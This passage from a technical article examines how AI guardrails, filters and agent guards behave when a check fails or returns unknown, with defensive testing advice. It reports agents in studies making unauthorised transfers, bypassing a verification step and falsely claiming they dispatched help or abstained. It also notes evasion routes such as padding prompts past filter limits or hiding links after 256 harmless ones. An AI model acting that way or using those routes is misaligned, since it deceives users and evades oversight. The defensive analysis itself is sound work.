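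An audit found the opposite error. Three of the five tools that could set a record's location didn't run the location check. The rule could find nothing wrong before a record existed, and the location wasn't checked when the agent created one. The team added the check to all five tools, along with a test that each one refuses a forbidden location.

Treating the condition as false is safe if the object doesn't exist and the system checks again before anyone can create it in a forbidden place. If the object exists but the data about it are missing, doing so is safe only when the rule requires the condition to be true.

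The other definition concerns rules that apply only in certain circumstances. An aircraft with protected medical status, for example, may not carry military supplies beyond the front line. Being beyond the line is lawful in itself, so the system treats it as a *guard*, a condition that must be true for the rule to apply. If a guard is false, the rule counts as satisfied.

This merges "not applicable" with "pass", which is harmless as long as the guard's value is known, because "satisfied" is the mildest verdict and never changes the combined result. But guards can only be true or false. If the aircraft's position is unknown, the first definition makes the guard false, and the second then makes the rule satisfied, so an unknown becomes a definite pass. The provenance would not show this, because it lists only guards that were true.

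B would fail in the same way if the firm wrote it as a rule with the guard "the recipient is an outsider". The guard would be false for "garage-partners", and the log would not show that B had been unable to judge.

Kekatos and colleagues point out that adding a guard can never cause a new refusal, and they count this as an advantage because guards can't create false alarms. It also means that a guard that is wrongly false can only make the system more permissive. They leave uncertain guards to future work. One solution would be to try both values of an unknown guard:

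| Guard | Rest of the rule satisfied | Rest of the rule violated |
|---|---|---|
| true | satisfied | violated |
| false | satisfied | satisfied |
| unknown, under the two definitions | satisfied | satisfied |
| unknown, trying both values | satisfied | unknown |

Only one result changes, the one where the guard matters. If the aircraft carries no military supplies, its position is irrelevant to this rule.

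### Rejecting only on proof

FinVerify, which verifies figures reported by financial agents, has a stricter gate. It rejects a claim if any test proves a violation, even if another test has abstained. Otherwise it accepts the claim only if every required test passes, and it abstains if any of those passes is missing or if no test applies.

The system of Kekatos and colleagues has no such rule for actions that trigger none of its rules. The difference is reasonable because most of an agent's actions involve no particular risk, and holding all of them would stop the work. By contrast, a reported figure that no test covers is unverified.

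Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language-model judge on five sets of claims. The judge had to accept or reject each claim, so it abstained only if it had no claim to judge or gave no readable reply. Each cell gives FinVerify's count first and the judge's second.

| Benchmark | Claims | Wrong claims accepted | Correct claims rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 | 21 / 120 | 65 / 12 | 67 / 1 |
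| FinQA | 600 | 49 / 26 | 46 / 333 | 83 / 24 |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 43 / 15 | 13 / 338 | 39 / 5 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 | 4 / 10 | 6 / 22 | 17 / 0 |
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 1 / 4 | 17 / 247 | 4 / 3 |

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where it could compare claims with figures and formulas that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. On FinQA and TAT-QA it had only a passage and a table, and it accepted more wrong claims than the judge did. A gate that requires every test to pass can still accept a wrong claim if the tests that would catch it can't run. The comparison favours FinVerify on the other three benchmarks because the judge didn't have access to all the same filings.

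Across the five benchmarks, FinVerify rejected 416 claims, but 147 of them (35%) were correct according to the benchmarks' labels, which casts doubt on the word "proof". The study includes no detailed analysis of these errors, but wrong inputs are a likely cause. A language model extracts each number along with its period, unit and source. The software confirms that the quoted text exists and contains the number, but not that the model assigned the right period or unit. If a unit is wrong, the software can calculate correctly and still find a violation that doesn't exist.

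As a partial safeguard, FinVerify counts a mismatch with an official formula as proof only if the software has identified the numbers by their filed names or periods, not just by their order. Kekatos and colleagues go further by carrying the doubt into later steps. If only the word list identifies a record as sensitive, a rule about sensitive records can produce a presumed violation but not a definite one. FinVerify could likewise mark a rejection as presumed when it depends on the model's reading of a unit.

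Whether an abstention by FinVerify is a sign of error can depend on the material. On Agent Finance Reasoning, which contains answers from real agent runs, abstentions are almost no help in telling whether a claim is wrong. The counts imply that 34 of the 67 claims on which FinVerify abstained were wrong, or 51%, compared with 53% of all claims in the set. If a program accepted these 67 claims too, the share of accepted claims that were correct would fall from 77% to 65%. On FinQA, 43 of the 83 claims on which FinVerify abstained were wrong, or 52%, compared with about one in five overall. Part of that difference probably comes from 24 answers that contained no usable number and counted as wrong.

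### An advisory guard that gives no answer

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) specifies what an agent should do when its guard gives no verdict. The system adds a guard model and a set of written instructions to an agent. After each task, another language model revises the instructions based on what happened. The instructions include a guard policy for interpreting the verdicts "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown".

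The prompt for the revising model includes the policy for "unknown" as an example, in which an agent has treated an unknown verdict as clearance. Under the corrected policy, an unknown verdict means that the guard's availability is uncertain, and is "not proof of safety or proof of risk". The agent may continue only after independently checking the user's original goal and the descriptions of the available tools.

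This avoids both automatic answers, but the agent does the "independent" check itself. The guard only advises, and the agent decides. A hidden instruction in a claim file that misled the firm's agent could also distort the agent's check. The policy seems adequate for an honest mistake by the agent, but weak against an attacker who can make the guard time out.

The prompt also treats safety blocks and technical failures differently. If the guard has stopped an action for safety reasons, the revised instructions must not teach the agent to reach the same result another way. After a timeout or a tool error, they may recommend another valid method. This works only if the software reports which of the two happened, because a wrapper that turns a block into a generic error would encourage the agent to work around the block.

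On a sequence of 1,024 tasks, SafeCoEvo had unsafe outcomes on 14.0%, compared with 28.4% for the same system without updates and 24.1% for SHE, a competing system that also revises its safety instructions. SafeCoEvo completed 76.1% of the tasks, compared with 43.8% for the version without updates and 63.9% for SHE. On 300 new tasks, the unsafe share was 7.7% for SafeCoEvo and 29.2% for SHE. But on the 100 new tasks that tested general safety rather than resistance to attacks, SafeCoEvo had more unsafe outcomes than the version without updates, 23% compared with 17%.

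None of these figures measures the policy on unknown verdicts. Cheng and colleagues don't test the policy separately, and the example doesn't show that the system adopted it during the experiment. The guard's training uses only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", so the guard isn't trained to abstain when it is unsure.

One of their logged runs shows the risk of leaving the decision to the agent. A user reported power cuts in the northern part of a city, and the agent found three grids labelled only sectors 1, 2 and 3. It noted that nothing explicitly linked "northern" to any of them, then sent a repair team to sector 1 and tried to restore its power. A later status query still showed no team on its way, but the agent told the user it had dispatched one. The system then stored the lesson that acknowledging an ambiguity doesn't resolve it.

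### Agents that see the reason to stop and continue

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AGENTABSTAIN* that such behaviour is common. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each task, while the other version has a single change that gives the agent a reason not to act, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory sources. An agent succeeds on a pair only if it acts in the first version and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

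Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. Stronger models have appeared since the team submitted the study in May 2026, but they may not be better at stopping. Within the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

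Some reasons to stop emerged only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the decisive information from a tool and continued anyway. The failures therefore came mostly from how agents responded to the information, and if a monitor only passes its verdict to the agent, the agent could continue despite that too.

Liu and colleagues compared what each agent did with what it said:

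| Outcome when the agent should stop | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| It held back and said so | 59.9% |
| It held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| It went ahead | 19.7% |
| It went ahead and then said it had abstained | 2.6% |

An agent that stops without saying so does no direct harm, but the user doesn't learn that the task is unresolved or why. The last outcome, which occurred in 115 runs, is the most dangerous because the agent takes an action that may be irreversible and gives a false assurance. In tasks that required changing something, GPT-5.1 produced this outcome in 10.1% of the runs where it should have stopped, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

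Several failures involved a missing check. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that the tool for verifying a transfer was missing and then made an unauthorised transfer of $500. Claude Opus 4.7 used another tool to bypass a required verification step. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

When a tool failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always stopped in tasks they could otherwise complete, while DeepSeek V3.2 stopped in only 31% of such tasks. Conflicting evidence was much harder, and no model succeeded on more than 40% of those pairs. Agents may therefore respond better to an explicit error than to a vague or contradictory verdict, although the benchmark didn't test verdicts from guards.

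For the insurance firm, these results favour letting the mail tool decide whether to send an email. If A times out, the mail tool can hold the email whatever the agent concludes from the timeout. The firm should also use the mail tool's log to establish what happened, because an agent's statement that it sent nothing is weak evidence.

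## What commercial AI filters do when a check does not run

The mail tool can hold an email after a timeout only if the timeout is reported to it. Many firms buy their checks from a cloud provider, whose software determines whether a request continues without the check and how much it reports to the customer's program about what happened.

### Successful responses that nobody filtered

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service, which filters both the prompt and the model's answer. If the filter rejects a prompt, the caller receives an error with status code 400. If the filter is down or too slow to check an answer, the request completes unfiltered with status 200, the web's code for success. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described this in October 2024, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* still did in April 2026. The only trace is an error object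 inside the response:

```
"finish_reason": "stop",
"content_filter_results": {
    "error": { "code": "content_filter_error", ... }
}
```

The field `finish_reason` records why the model stopped writing. Its value is "stop" or "length" whether the answer passed the filter or was not filtered, so a program that reads only this field can't tell the two cases apart. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object as well.

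They also have to check the right field. The documentation of October 2024 and Microsoft's version of November 2025 both put the error in `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". It isn't clear whether Microsoft has since changed the service or only corrected the page.

In a post on Microsoft Tech Community's *content filter* page, a developer described adding a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting to a blocklist. The filter blocked prompts containing the term, but in January 2025 an answer containing it came through. The singular field held the error, the plural field was empty, and `finish_reason` was "stop". A program that checked only the plural field for errors would have treated the answer as clean. According to the post's title, this happened every time, so the cause was probably not a brief outage.

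It is safer to require a result for every category than to look for an error:

```
r = choice.get("content_filter_results") or {}
needed = ["hate", "self_harm", "sexual", "violence"]
clean = all(r.get(c, {}).get("filtered") is False for c in needed)
```

This code rejects the developer's response no matter which field holds the error. It also rejects every answer if the customer hasn't switched on detailed results, but the customer would notice that immediately.

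Google's filter, Model Armor, can leave even less of a trace when a check does not run. Customers can connect it to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where they run Google's models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (October 2026 version), the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Regional unavailability isn't a temporary fault, so if the platform handles a firm's requests in a region without Model Armor, it screens none of them.

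A missing filter doesn't stop a request, but the request fails with an error if the customer's template, which holds the filter settings, doesn't exist in the region. In the mode that blocks violations, the integration also still reports problems with permissions or quotas.

*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, warns that a normal answer doesn't prove that any screening took place. It recommends turning on Google's logging service and counting skipped screenings separately from those that found nothing.

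The customer's settings may also determine whether another filter still works during a Model Armor outage. If a request names a Model Armor template, the platform ignores its own built-in safety filters. If the customer instead uses "floor settings", which apply to a whole project, the platform can run both Model Armor and the built-in filters and apply the stricter result, so the built-in filters would presumably still work during an outage.

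### Whether anything matched and whether the filters ran

A program that calls Model Armor directly receives more information. The response described in Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* has separate fields for whether any filter found something (`filterMatchState`) and whether all, some or none of the filters ran (`invocationResult`).

| `filterMatchState` | `invocationResult` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
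| MATCH_FOUND | SUCCESS or PARTIAL | fail |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | SUCCESS | pass |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | PARTIAL or FAILURE | unknown |

The verdicts in the last column follow from Kleene's AND, under which one match settles the result even if other filters didn't run. A caller who reads only `filterMatchState` can't tell the last two rows apart and can take "not screened" for "clean". Google's wording makes this mistake easy. It defines NO_MATCH_FOUND as the state in which no filter matched, which is also true if no filter ran, yet adds that the input therefore passed all filters.

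Google Cloud's *TemplateMetadata* also lists an option, `ignore_partial_invocation_failures`, that lets customers disregard the failure of some filters. The response includes this setting, so an auditor can at least see that it was on.

Each filter also has its own `executionState`, which is EXECUTION_SKIPPED if the filter didn't run properly. Long texts can cause this even when the service is working. According to Google Cloud's November 2026 limits, the filters for jailbreaks and harmful content screen up to 65,536 tokens, while the filter for sensitive data handles about 130,000. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens. If the jailbreak filter finds something, it returns MATCH_FOUND. If it finds nothing, it returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED with a message about the limit, since the rest of the prompt could contain a jailbreak. The sensitive-data filter can screen the whole prompt and return an ordinary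 result.

Google Cloud's handling of text over the length limit has improved since June 2025, when its documentation said that such text made detection less accurate but returned no error. At that time, a long prompt with a jailbreak near the end could have come back as clean.

The new value can hide a match when a template contains exclusion rules, which exempt certain matches from a filter. Model Armor evaluates these rules only on the first half megabyte of text. If a longer text triggers a filter and no exclusion covers the match in that part, the filter returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of MATCH_FOUND. This is logically sound, because Model Armor can't confirm whether an exclusion applies. But a program that lets skipped results through would pass a text in which the filter had found something. An attacker could cause this by padding a harmful prompt.

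Model Armor scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text. This limit is harder to notice because Google Cloud lists no special result for a text that exceeds it. An attacker might therefore hide a malicious link by placing it after 256 harmless ones.

Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon released for general use in August 2025, distinguish several kinds of non-answer. A language model translates a question and its answer into logic, and a solver compares them with a policy that the customer has written as formal rules. The definite results are VALID and INVALID. The others give the caller different things to do:

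| Result | Meaning | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| SATISFIABLE | The answer is right under some assumptions and wrong under others | The missing facts |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The stated facts contradict each other or the policy | A corrected question or policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Different translations into logic disagree | Clearer wording |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds what the check can process in time | A shorter or divided text |
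| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The check couldn't express the text in the policy's terms | A broader policy, or nothing if the text is off-topic |

The IMPOSSIBLE result prevents a false pass. In ordinary logic, contradictory facts imply any answer, so without this result a check could pass a wrong one. NO_TRANSLATIONS is less precise because it covers both off-topic text, which is "not applicable", and relevant text that the policy has no terms for, which is "unknown". At release, the checks reported their findings but did not block anything, so the customer's program had to handle all seven results.

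### Opposite defaults in libraries and gateways

Customers often reach these filters through a library or a *gateway*, software that passes requests between an application and one or more model providers. Either one is another place where an unknown verdict can change.

OpenAI publishes a library that runs checks around calls to its models. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check fails to execute, for example because of an invalid model name, it returns `tripwire_triggered=False` by default, the same value it returns for harmless text, and the request continues. An optional strict mode raises an error instead. Without strict mode, a typo in the settings could disable a check until someone corrects it, while requests continue as normal.

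OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe" and the strict mode "Fail-Secure". MITRE uses "failing safe" to mean the opposite of failing open, so a security engineer who knows MITRE's usage could easily choose the wrong mode.

A library from the security company Mend has the same two modes and the same default, but it reports the failure separately. Mend's *Error handling* describes a result with `enforcement_triggered=False` and `execution_failed=True`, along with the original error. The request still continues, but a program can check `execution_failed` and stop it.

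The gateway company TrueFoundry lets customers choose, for each check, whether an error in the check blocks the request. According to its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, as of November 2026, "Enforce" blocks a request after a violation or an error, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks only after a violation, and "Audit" never blocks. TrueFoundry recommends starting with "Audit", moving to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", and using "Enforce" where a firm needs strict compliance.

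These settings help only if the gateway detects the error. According to TrueFoundry's description of its connection to Model Armor, the gateway bases its decision on `filterMatchState` and on matches in the individual filters. If it checks nothing else, even "Enforce" would let unscreened text through, because a skipped filter would look the same as a filter that found no match.

Some checks don't run even when nothing has failed. TrueFoundry's gateway doesn't apply output checks to streamed answers, which reach the user piece by piece, because these checks need the complete text. Developers who use streaming to make a chat window feel faster therefore lose the output checks.

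LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has the opposite default for attachments it sends to Model Armor. If a document can't be scanned, LiteLLM blocks the request with status 400 and gives the reason. This can happen because the file is over 4 MB, its data is damaged, the request contains only a link to it, or Model Armor has an error. Setting `fail_on_error` to false lets the unscanned document through.

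Suppose the insurance firm's claim file is a 5 MB PDF. Google's platform doesn't support document screening through its Model Armor integration. If the firm calls Model Armor directly, the service skips the file because it is over the size limit. If the firm uses Model Armor through LiteLLM, the file isn't scanned either, but LiteLLM blocks the request. It is the only one of the three routes that does so by default.

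| Product and date | Cause | What the caller receives | Request proceeds? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, April 2026 | Filter down or late | Status 200 and the answer | yes | Error object in the response |
| Model Armor through Google's platform, October 2026 | Unreachable, internal error or not in the region | An ordinary answer | yes | Google's logs, if switched on |
| The same | Template missing in the region | "Template not found" | no | The error |
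| Model Armor called directly, November 2026 | Text over the token limit | EXECUTION_SKIPPED if nothing matched | caller decides | The filter's state and a message |
| Bedrock Automated Reasoning, August 2025 | Missing facts, ambiguity or complexity | One of five inconclusive results | caller decides | The result itself |
| OpenAI's library, undated | Check fails to execute | `tripwire_triggered=False` | yes, by default | No separate field in the quickstart |
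| Mend's library, undated | Check fails to execute | `execution_failed=True` | yes, by default | That field and the original error |
| TrueFoundry, November 2026 | Check times out or its provider is down | A block or an ordinary answer | depends on the setting | Request traces |
| LiteLLM, undated | Attachment can't be scanned | Status 400 | no, by default | The reason in the error |

These are documented behaviours, and the developer's response from January 2025 is the only example here from a live system. The documentation doesn't cover how often the filters fail to run.

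### Showing text before the verdict arrives

A filter can also let text through before it finishes checking. By default, Azure OpenAI holds back each portion of a streamed answer until the filter has checked it. With the *asynchronous filter*, the user sees the text immediately while the filter runs in the background. In October 2024, this option was a preview for approved customers. The April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Content streaming* lists it as generally available to all customers.

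If the filter finds a violation, the service sends a signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly 170 English words. Until then the text passes provisionally, much like a runtime monitor's "presumably true" verdict, which later evidence can overturn. Microsoft recommends that applications remove the offending text from the screen once the signal arrives.

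A program has to track `check_offset`, the position up to which the filter has finished, to know which text still has only a temporary pass. In Microsoft's example of a blocked answer, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". One message marks a range ending at character 1,056 as "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The next message flags protected text in the same range. `check_offset` stays at 65 in both messages, but a program that ignored it and took the first message as final would have cleared the lyrics.

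A program can also miss a filter result at the end of a stream. In the example of a harmless answer, the last filter result arrives after the model's "stop" signal, so a program that stops reading at that signal treats a temporary pass as final. The program should wait for the marker that closes the stream and treat a missing last result as unknown.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a similar choice for its Bedrock filters. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes an asynchronous mode and a default synchronous mode, which holds back text until the filters have checked it.

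Asynchronous filtering makes sense if the application can undo its actions. A chat window can delete a paragraph after showing it, although the user may already have read it. A mail tool needs the final verdict before sending an email because it can't delete the email from someone else's inbox.

TrueFoundry's gateway makes a similar distinction. It can check a prompt while the model is working on it, and cancels the model's work if the check fails, but checks on tool calls must finish before the tool runs. A prompt check that looks for a customer's personal data may find it only after the prompt has reached an outside model provider. TrueFoundry's redaction step avoids this by removing such data before the model receives the prompt.

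### What security guidance adds

In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its Top 10 list of web application risks. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten*, the category covers software that doesn't prevent an unusual situation, doesn't recognise it, or responds to it badly or not at all.

When a check does not run, Azure OpenAI's filter reports the error, and the customer's program is left to handle it. MITRE lists "Detection of Error Condition Without Action" as a weakness. An example would be a program that receives the error object and displays the answer anyway. Another is a handler that catches every kind of error, logs it and carries on. If a developer turns on the strict mode of OpenAI's library but wraps the call in such a handler, the request proceeds just as it would by default.

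The default in OpenAI's library closely fits the definition in CWE-636, MITRE's entry on failing open, because the library also offers strict mode, which is more secure. The definition leaves out the consequences of an outage, so it doesn't settle whether failing open is ever justified.

MITRE's example in the entry is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the intended machine. If its address table overflows, it may start sending messages to every machine, and an attacker can cause the overflow on purpose to listen in. MITRE suggests limiting how much of the table one connection can fill, letting administrators configure the response to a failure, and choosing safe defaults. A firm could similarly limit how many requests one user can send to a classifier, so that no single user can overload it and make everyone's requests go unchecked.

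MITRE also warns that failing open gives administrators a false sense of security, and notes that companies rarely report such design flaws publicly. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that these defaults are harmless.

### Making each check fail on purpose

Documentation can be out of date, and it can't cover the code a firm has written around a filter. An operator can find out what a chain really does by making its checks fail:

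1. For each check, write down what the chain should do after a timeout, a crash and an empty reply.
2. Point the mail tool at a test mailbox. Send one email that every check should pass and one that each check in turn should fail, and confirm that the chain sends the first and blocks the others.
3. Replace one check with a stand-in that accepts the request and never answers. Then have the stand-in close the connection, and finally have it report success with empty text. Send the harmless email each time.
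4. Compare what arrived in the mailbox with the intended action, and look for the unknown and its cause in the log.
5. Repeat the three failures with an email that another check fails. The chain should block it every time.

Without the second step, a chain that blocks nothing would seem to handle some failures correctly. For example, when a customer turns on the integration from the command line, by default Model Armor's floor settings inspect content without blocking it. The last step reveals code that discards one check's fail verdict when another check breaks down.

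The insurance firm has to test six components, because C's risk model, deep check and quick check can fail separately. That makes 18 runs with the harmless email and another 18 with emails that a different check fails. Some results might look like this:

| Forced failure | Intended action | Actual action | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A times out | hold | sent | The `else` branch sends everything that isn't a fail |
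| A returns empty text | hold | held | none |
| B crashes | hold | sent | An error handler returns an empty list of matches |
| C's risk model returns nothing | run the deep check | ran the quick check | The missing score became NaN |
| D crashes | hold | sent | The code treats a crash like a record that isn't due yet |

In the fourth row, the harmless email was correctly sent, but the wrong check approved it. The operator has to look at more than the mailbox to catch this error.

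A test stand-in for a commercial filter should return the response that the provider documents for a failed check. For Azure OpenAI, that response has HTTP status 200 and contains an ordinary answer and an error object, which the test should place under each field name in turn. Returning status 500 instead would test a different part of the program.

Real failures make better tests where an operator can cause them safely. An invalid model name makes a check in OpenAI's library fail, and a harmless text of more than 65,536 tokens makes some of Model Armor's filters return EXECUTION_SKIPPED. Removing Model Armor's permissions would be a misleading test of an outage, because Google's platform can report a permission error but skips screening if the service is unreachable.

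The operator can't put a stand-in between Google's platform and Model Armor, because that call happens inside Google's systems. An operator that needs to test this step can instead call Model Armor from its own code before and after each call to the model. Its code then receives `invocationResult` directly and can decide what to do when the filters didn't run.

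## Whether to block, pass or review an unresolved case

Someone has to decide how a chain should handle failed checks before an operator can test how it handles them. The insurance firm can send an unresolved email, block it or have a person review it. The best choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how likely the email is to be harmful.

### What each choice costs

Let *q* be the probability that an email is harmful, given that its verdict is unknown. *H* is the loss if the firm sends a harmful email, *L* is the loss if it refuses a legitimate one, and *R* is the price of a review, including the delay. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

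```
pass:    q × H
block:   (1 - q) × L
review:  R
```

Comparing the expected losses in pairs gives the thresholds. Passing has a lower expected loss than blocking if *q* is below *L*/(*H* + *L*), and a lower expected loss than review if *q* is below *R*/*H*. Blocking has a lower expected loss than review if *q* is above 1 − *R*/*L*. If *R* exceeds *HL*/(*H* + *L*), review never has the lowest expected loss.

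Suppose a leaked claim file costs the firm $5,000, a refused email costs $20 and a review costs $10. Without reviewers, the firm should block unresolved emails when *q* is above 0.4%. With reviewers, it should pass them when *q* is below 0.2%, review them when *q* is between 0.2% and 50%, and block them when *q* is above 50%.

This is a version of a rule that Chow published for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates the rule as saying that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Here, the firm should order a review when both *qH* and (1 − *q*)*L* exceed *R*.

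Reviewer mistakes make the range for review much narrower. If reviewers miss one harmful email in five, a review costs *R* + 0.2*qH* and is the cheapest choice only when *q* is between 0.25% and about 1%, instead of between 0.2% and 50%. Above about 1%, the cost of the review plus the expected loss from missed harmful emails exceeds the cost of refusing everything.

### An unknown as evidence of harm

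The share of unresolved emails that are harmful, *q*, equals the share of all emails that are harmful only if checks return unknown equally often for harmful and harmless emails. Suppose 0.1% of emails are harmful, and a check returns unknown for 1% of harmless emails and 10% of harmful ones. Of 100,000 emails, 100 are harmful and 10 of those are unresolved. Of the 99,900 harmless ones, 999 are unresolved. So *q* is 10 out of 1,009, or about 1%, which is ten times the share of all emails that are harmful.

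| Assumed *q* | Pass | Block | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the base rate | $5.00 | $19.98 | $10.00 |
| 0.99%, given the unknown | $49.55 | $19.80 | $10.00 |

A firm that used the base rate would pass these emails, at almost five times the cost of a review.

The other checks' verdicts are also evidence. If they pass 98% of harmless emails but only 10% of harmful ones, the chance that an unresolved email is harmful falls back to about 0.1% once it passes all of them. This assumes that the other checks' mistakes are unrelated to the unknown verdict. If the same unusual wording makes all the checks unreliable, their passes are much weaker evidence.

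Some evidence suggests that AI checks fail more often on sensitive material. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by running five small open models with two prompts each. At least one judge gave no usable answer on 5% and 6% of the pairs in two general tests, but on 21% in a safety test. These figures compare subject areas rather than harmful and harmless texts, so they don't give the ratio the firm needs. In the study of industrial controllers, all five unreadable replies concerned instructions that a safety check should stop. But FinVerify's abstentions on answers from real agent runs hardly indicated whether a claim was wrong.

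The firm therefore has to measure *q* for its own checks by having people review a random sample of unresolved emails. The sample must be large when *q* is small. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.2%, reviewers would have to examine about 1,500 unresolved emails without finding a harmful one.

It should also keep separate figures for each cause, because a refusal to judge is usually a stronger warning than a timeout. If attackers learn to trigger an unknown verdict every time, while harmless emails still do so 1% of the time, *q* rises to 9%, and a figure from last year's sample wouldn't reflect the change.

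### Checks that stop answering together

A backup check can reduce unknowns, but it helps much less if both checks depend on the same provider. If check A and its backup each give no answer 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time, or about one minute a week. If half of each check's failures instead come from a shared provider, both fail together about 0.5% of the time, or 50 minutes a week, which the formulas for independent checks don't account for.

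Services from two AI companies can still fail at the same time, because both may depend on the same network or cloud provider. On 5 December 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, affected customers that account for about 28% of the web traffic it handles. TechInformed reported that Anthropic's status page listed Claude.ai as unavailable that morning, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase blamed Cloudflare for an outage.

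Retries can also fail together. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that connects to several model providers, describes 100 evaluation agents that all retried at the same fixed interval after a brief provider error. Simultaneous retries can overload a service that is just recovering. Random, increasing delays spread the retries out.

During an outage, harmful and harmless emails are equally likely to be unresolved, so *q* starts at the base rate of 0.1%, and passing each email is cheapest at that rate. But if the firm passes every email without that check, an attacker who notices can send harmful requests while the outage lasts. With the costs above, a fourfold rise in the share of harmful emails is enough to make blocking cheaper than passing.

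Even if the backup answers, it may add little. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers. Each judged 91 to 93% of the pairs correctly, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula for effective votes, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer or a base architecture makes models' errors more similar. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among frontier judges, with an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

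Choosing a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two cheaper models built to make decisions. The errors of the two kinds were also correlated, so passing cases from one kind to the other gained little. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges and small open models were nearly uncorrelated (0.07), but the small models were right only 66% of the time, which is a poor basis for releasing a claim file.

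A simple rule on the firm's own servers is often a better backup for an outage. It can't replace A's judgment, but it can let through low-risk messages, such as an appointment reminder without attachments, while the firm holds the rest.

### The case for failing open, and certificate revocation

Failing open keeps a service available when a check breaks. It makes sense if the firm can undo the action or if a later check will catch the harm. If the agent only saves a draft that an employee will read before sending, *H* might be $50 instead of $5,000, and passing is cheapest until *q* reaches 20%.

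Web browsers tried failing open on a very large scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which links its name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to ask the issuer whether the certificate had been revoked whenever they connected to a site. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, defines *soft-fail* as accepting the certificate when no answer arrives and *hard-fail* as rejecting it.

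All the browsers used soft-fail because lookups sometimes fail by accident, and hotel networks often block them until the guest has logged in. Hard-fail would also let anyone who took down an issuer's server take down all the websites that depended on it.

But to exploit a stolen key, an attacker normally has to intercept the victim's connection to the site, and someone who can do that can usually block the revocation lookup too. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because the check fails when it is needed.

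Some attackers, such as those who control the connection near a site's servers, can intercept the site's traffic but not the lookup. Langley argued that soft-fail doesn't stop them either, because they can attach a saved answer that predates the revocation and usually remains valid for days, or use their control of the site to obtain a new certificate.

Kirk Hall defended soft-fail in *Certificate lifetimes* (2017), a CA/Browser Forum mailing-list discussion among browser makers and certificate issuers. Hall argued that even if 10% of lookups got no answer, a "revoked" answer to the other 90% would greatly improve security. The reply quoted Langley's seat-belt comparison. Hall's 90% is an average over all connections, but the security benefit depends on the lookup's success rate during an attack, which is zero if attackers always block it.

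Langley accepted soft-fail in some cases. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program with a revoked signature usually can't intercept the victim's lookups. Soft-fail then forces the attacker to gain control of the network as well, which is much harder. Whether soft-fail is useful therefore depends on whether the attacker can block the check.

Browser makers have since found ways to avoid the missing answer. Chrome began sending its users a short list of important revocations. To hide one of these, an attacker would have to block the updates continuously from the moment of revocation, rather than block a single lookup during the attack. Firefox stores a compressed list of all publicly logged revocations on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kilobytes a day, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Live lookups are disappearing. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit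 issuer, shut down its lookup service on 6 August 2025, Alden (2025) reported in *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure*.

The insurance firm could likewise store a copy of B's blocklist next to the mail tool. If the main database is down, B can still answer from the copy, which may be a few hours old. The firm would have to set a maximum age for the copy, after which B would return unknown.

Another solution is to make the requester supply the evidence. Langley suggested certificates that are valid only with a fresh confirmation from the issuer. An attacker gains nothing by suppressing the confirmation, because the check fails without it. The monitor for incident-response agents described earlier also treats a missing approval as a failure.

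### The case for failing closed, and two outages

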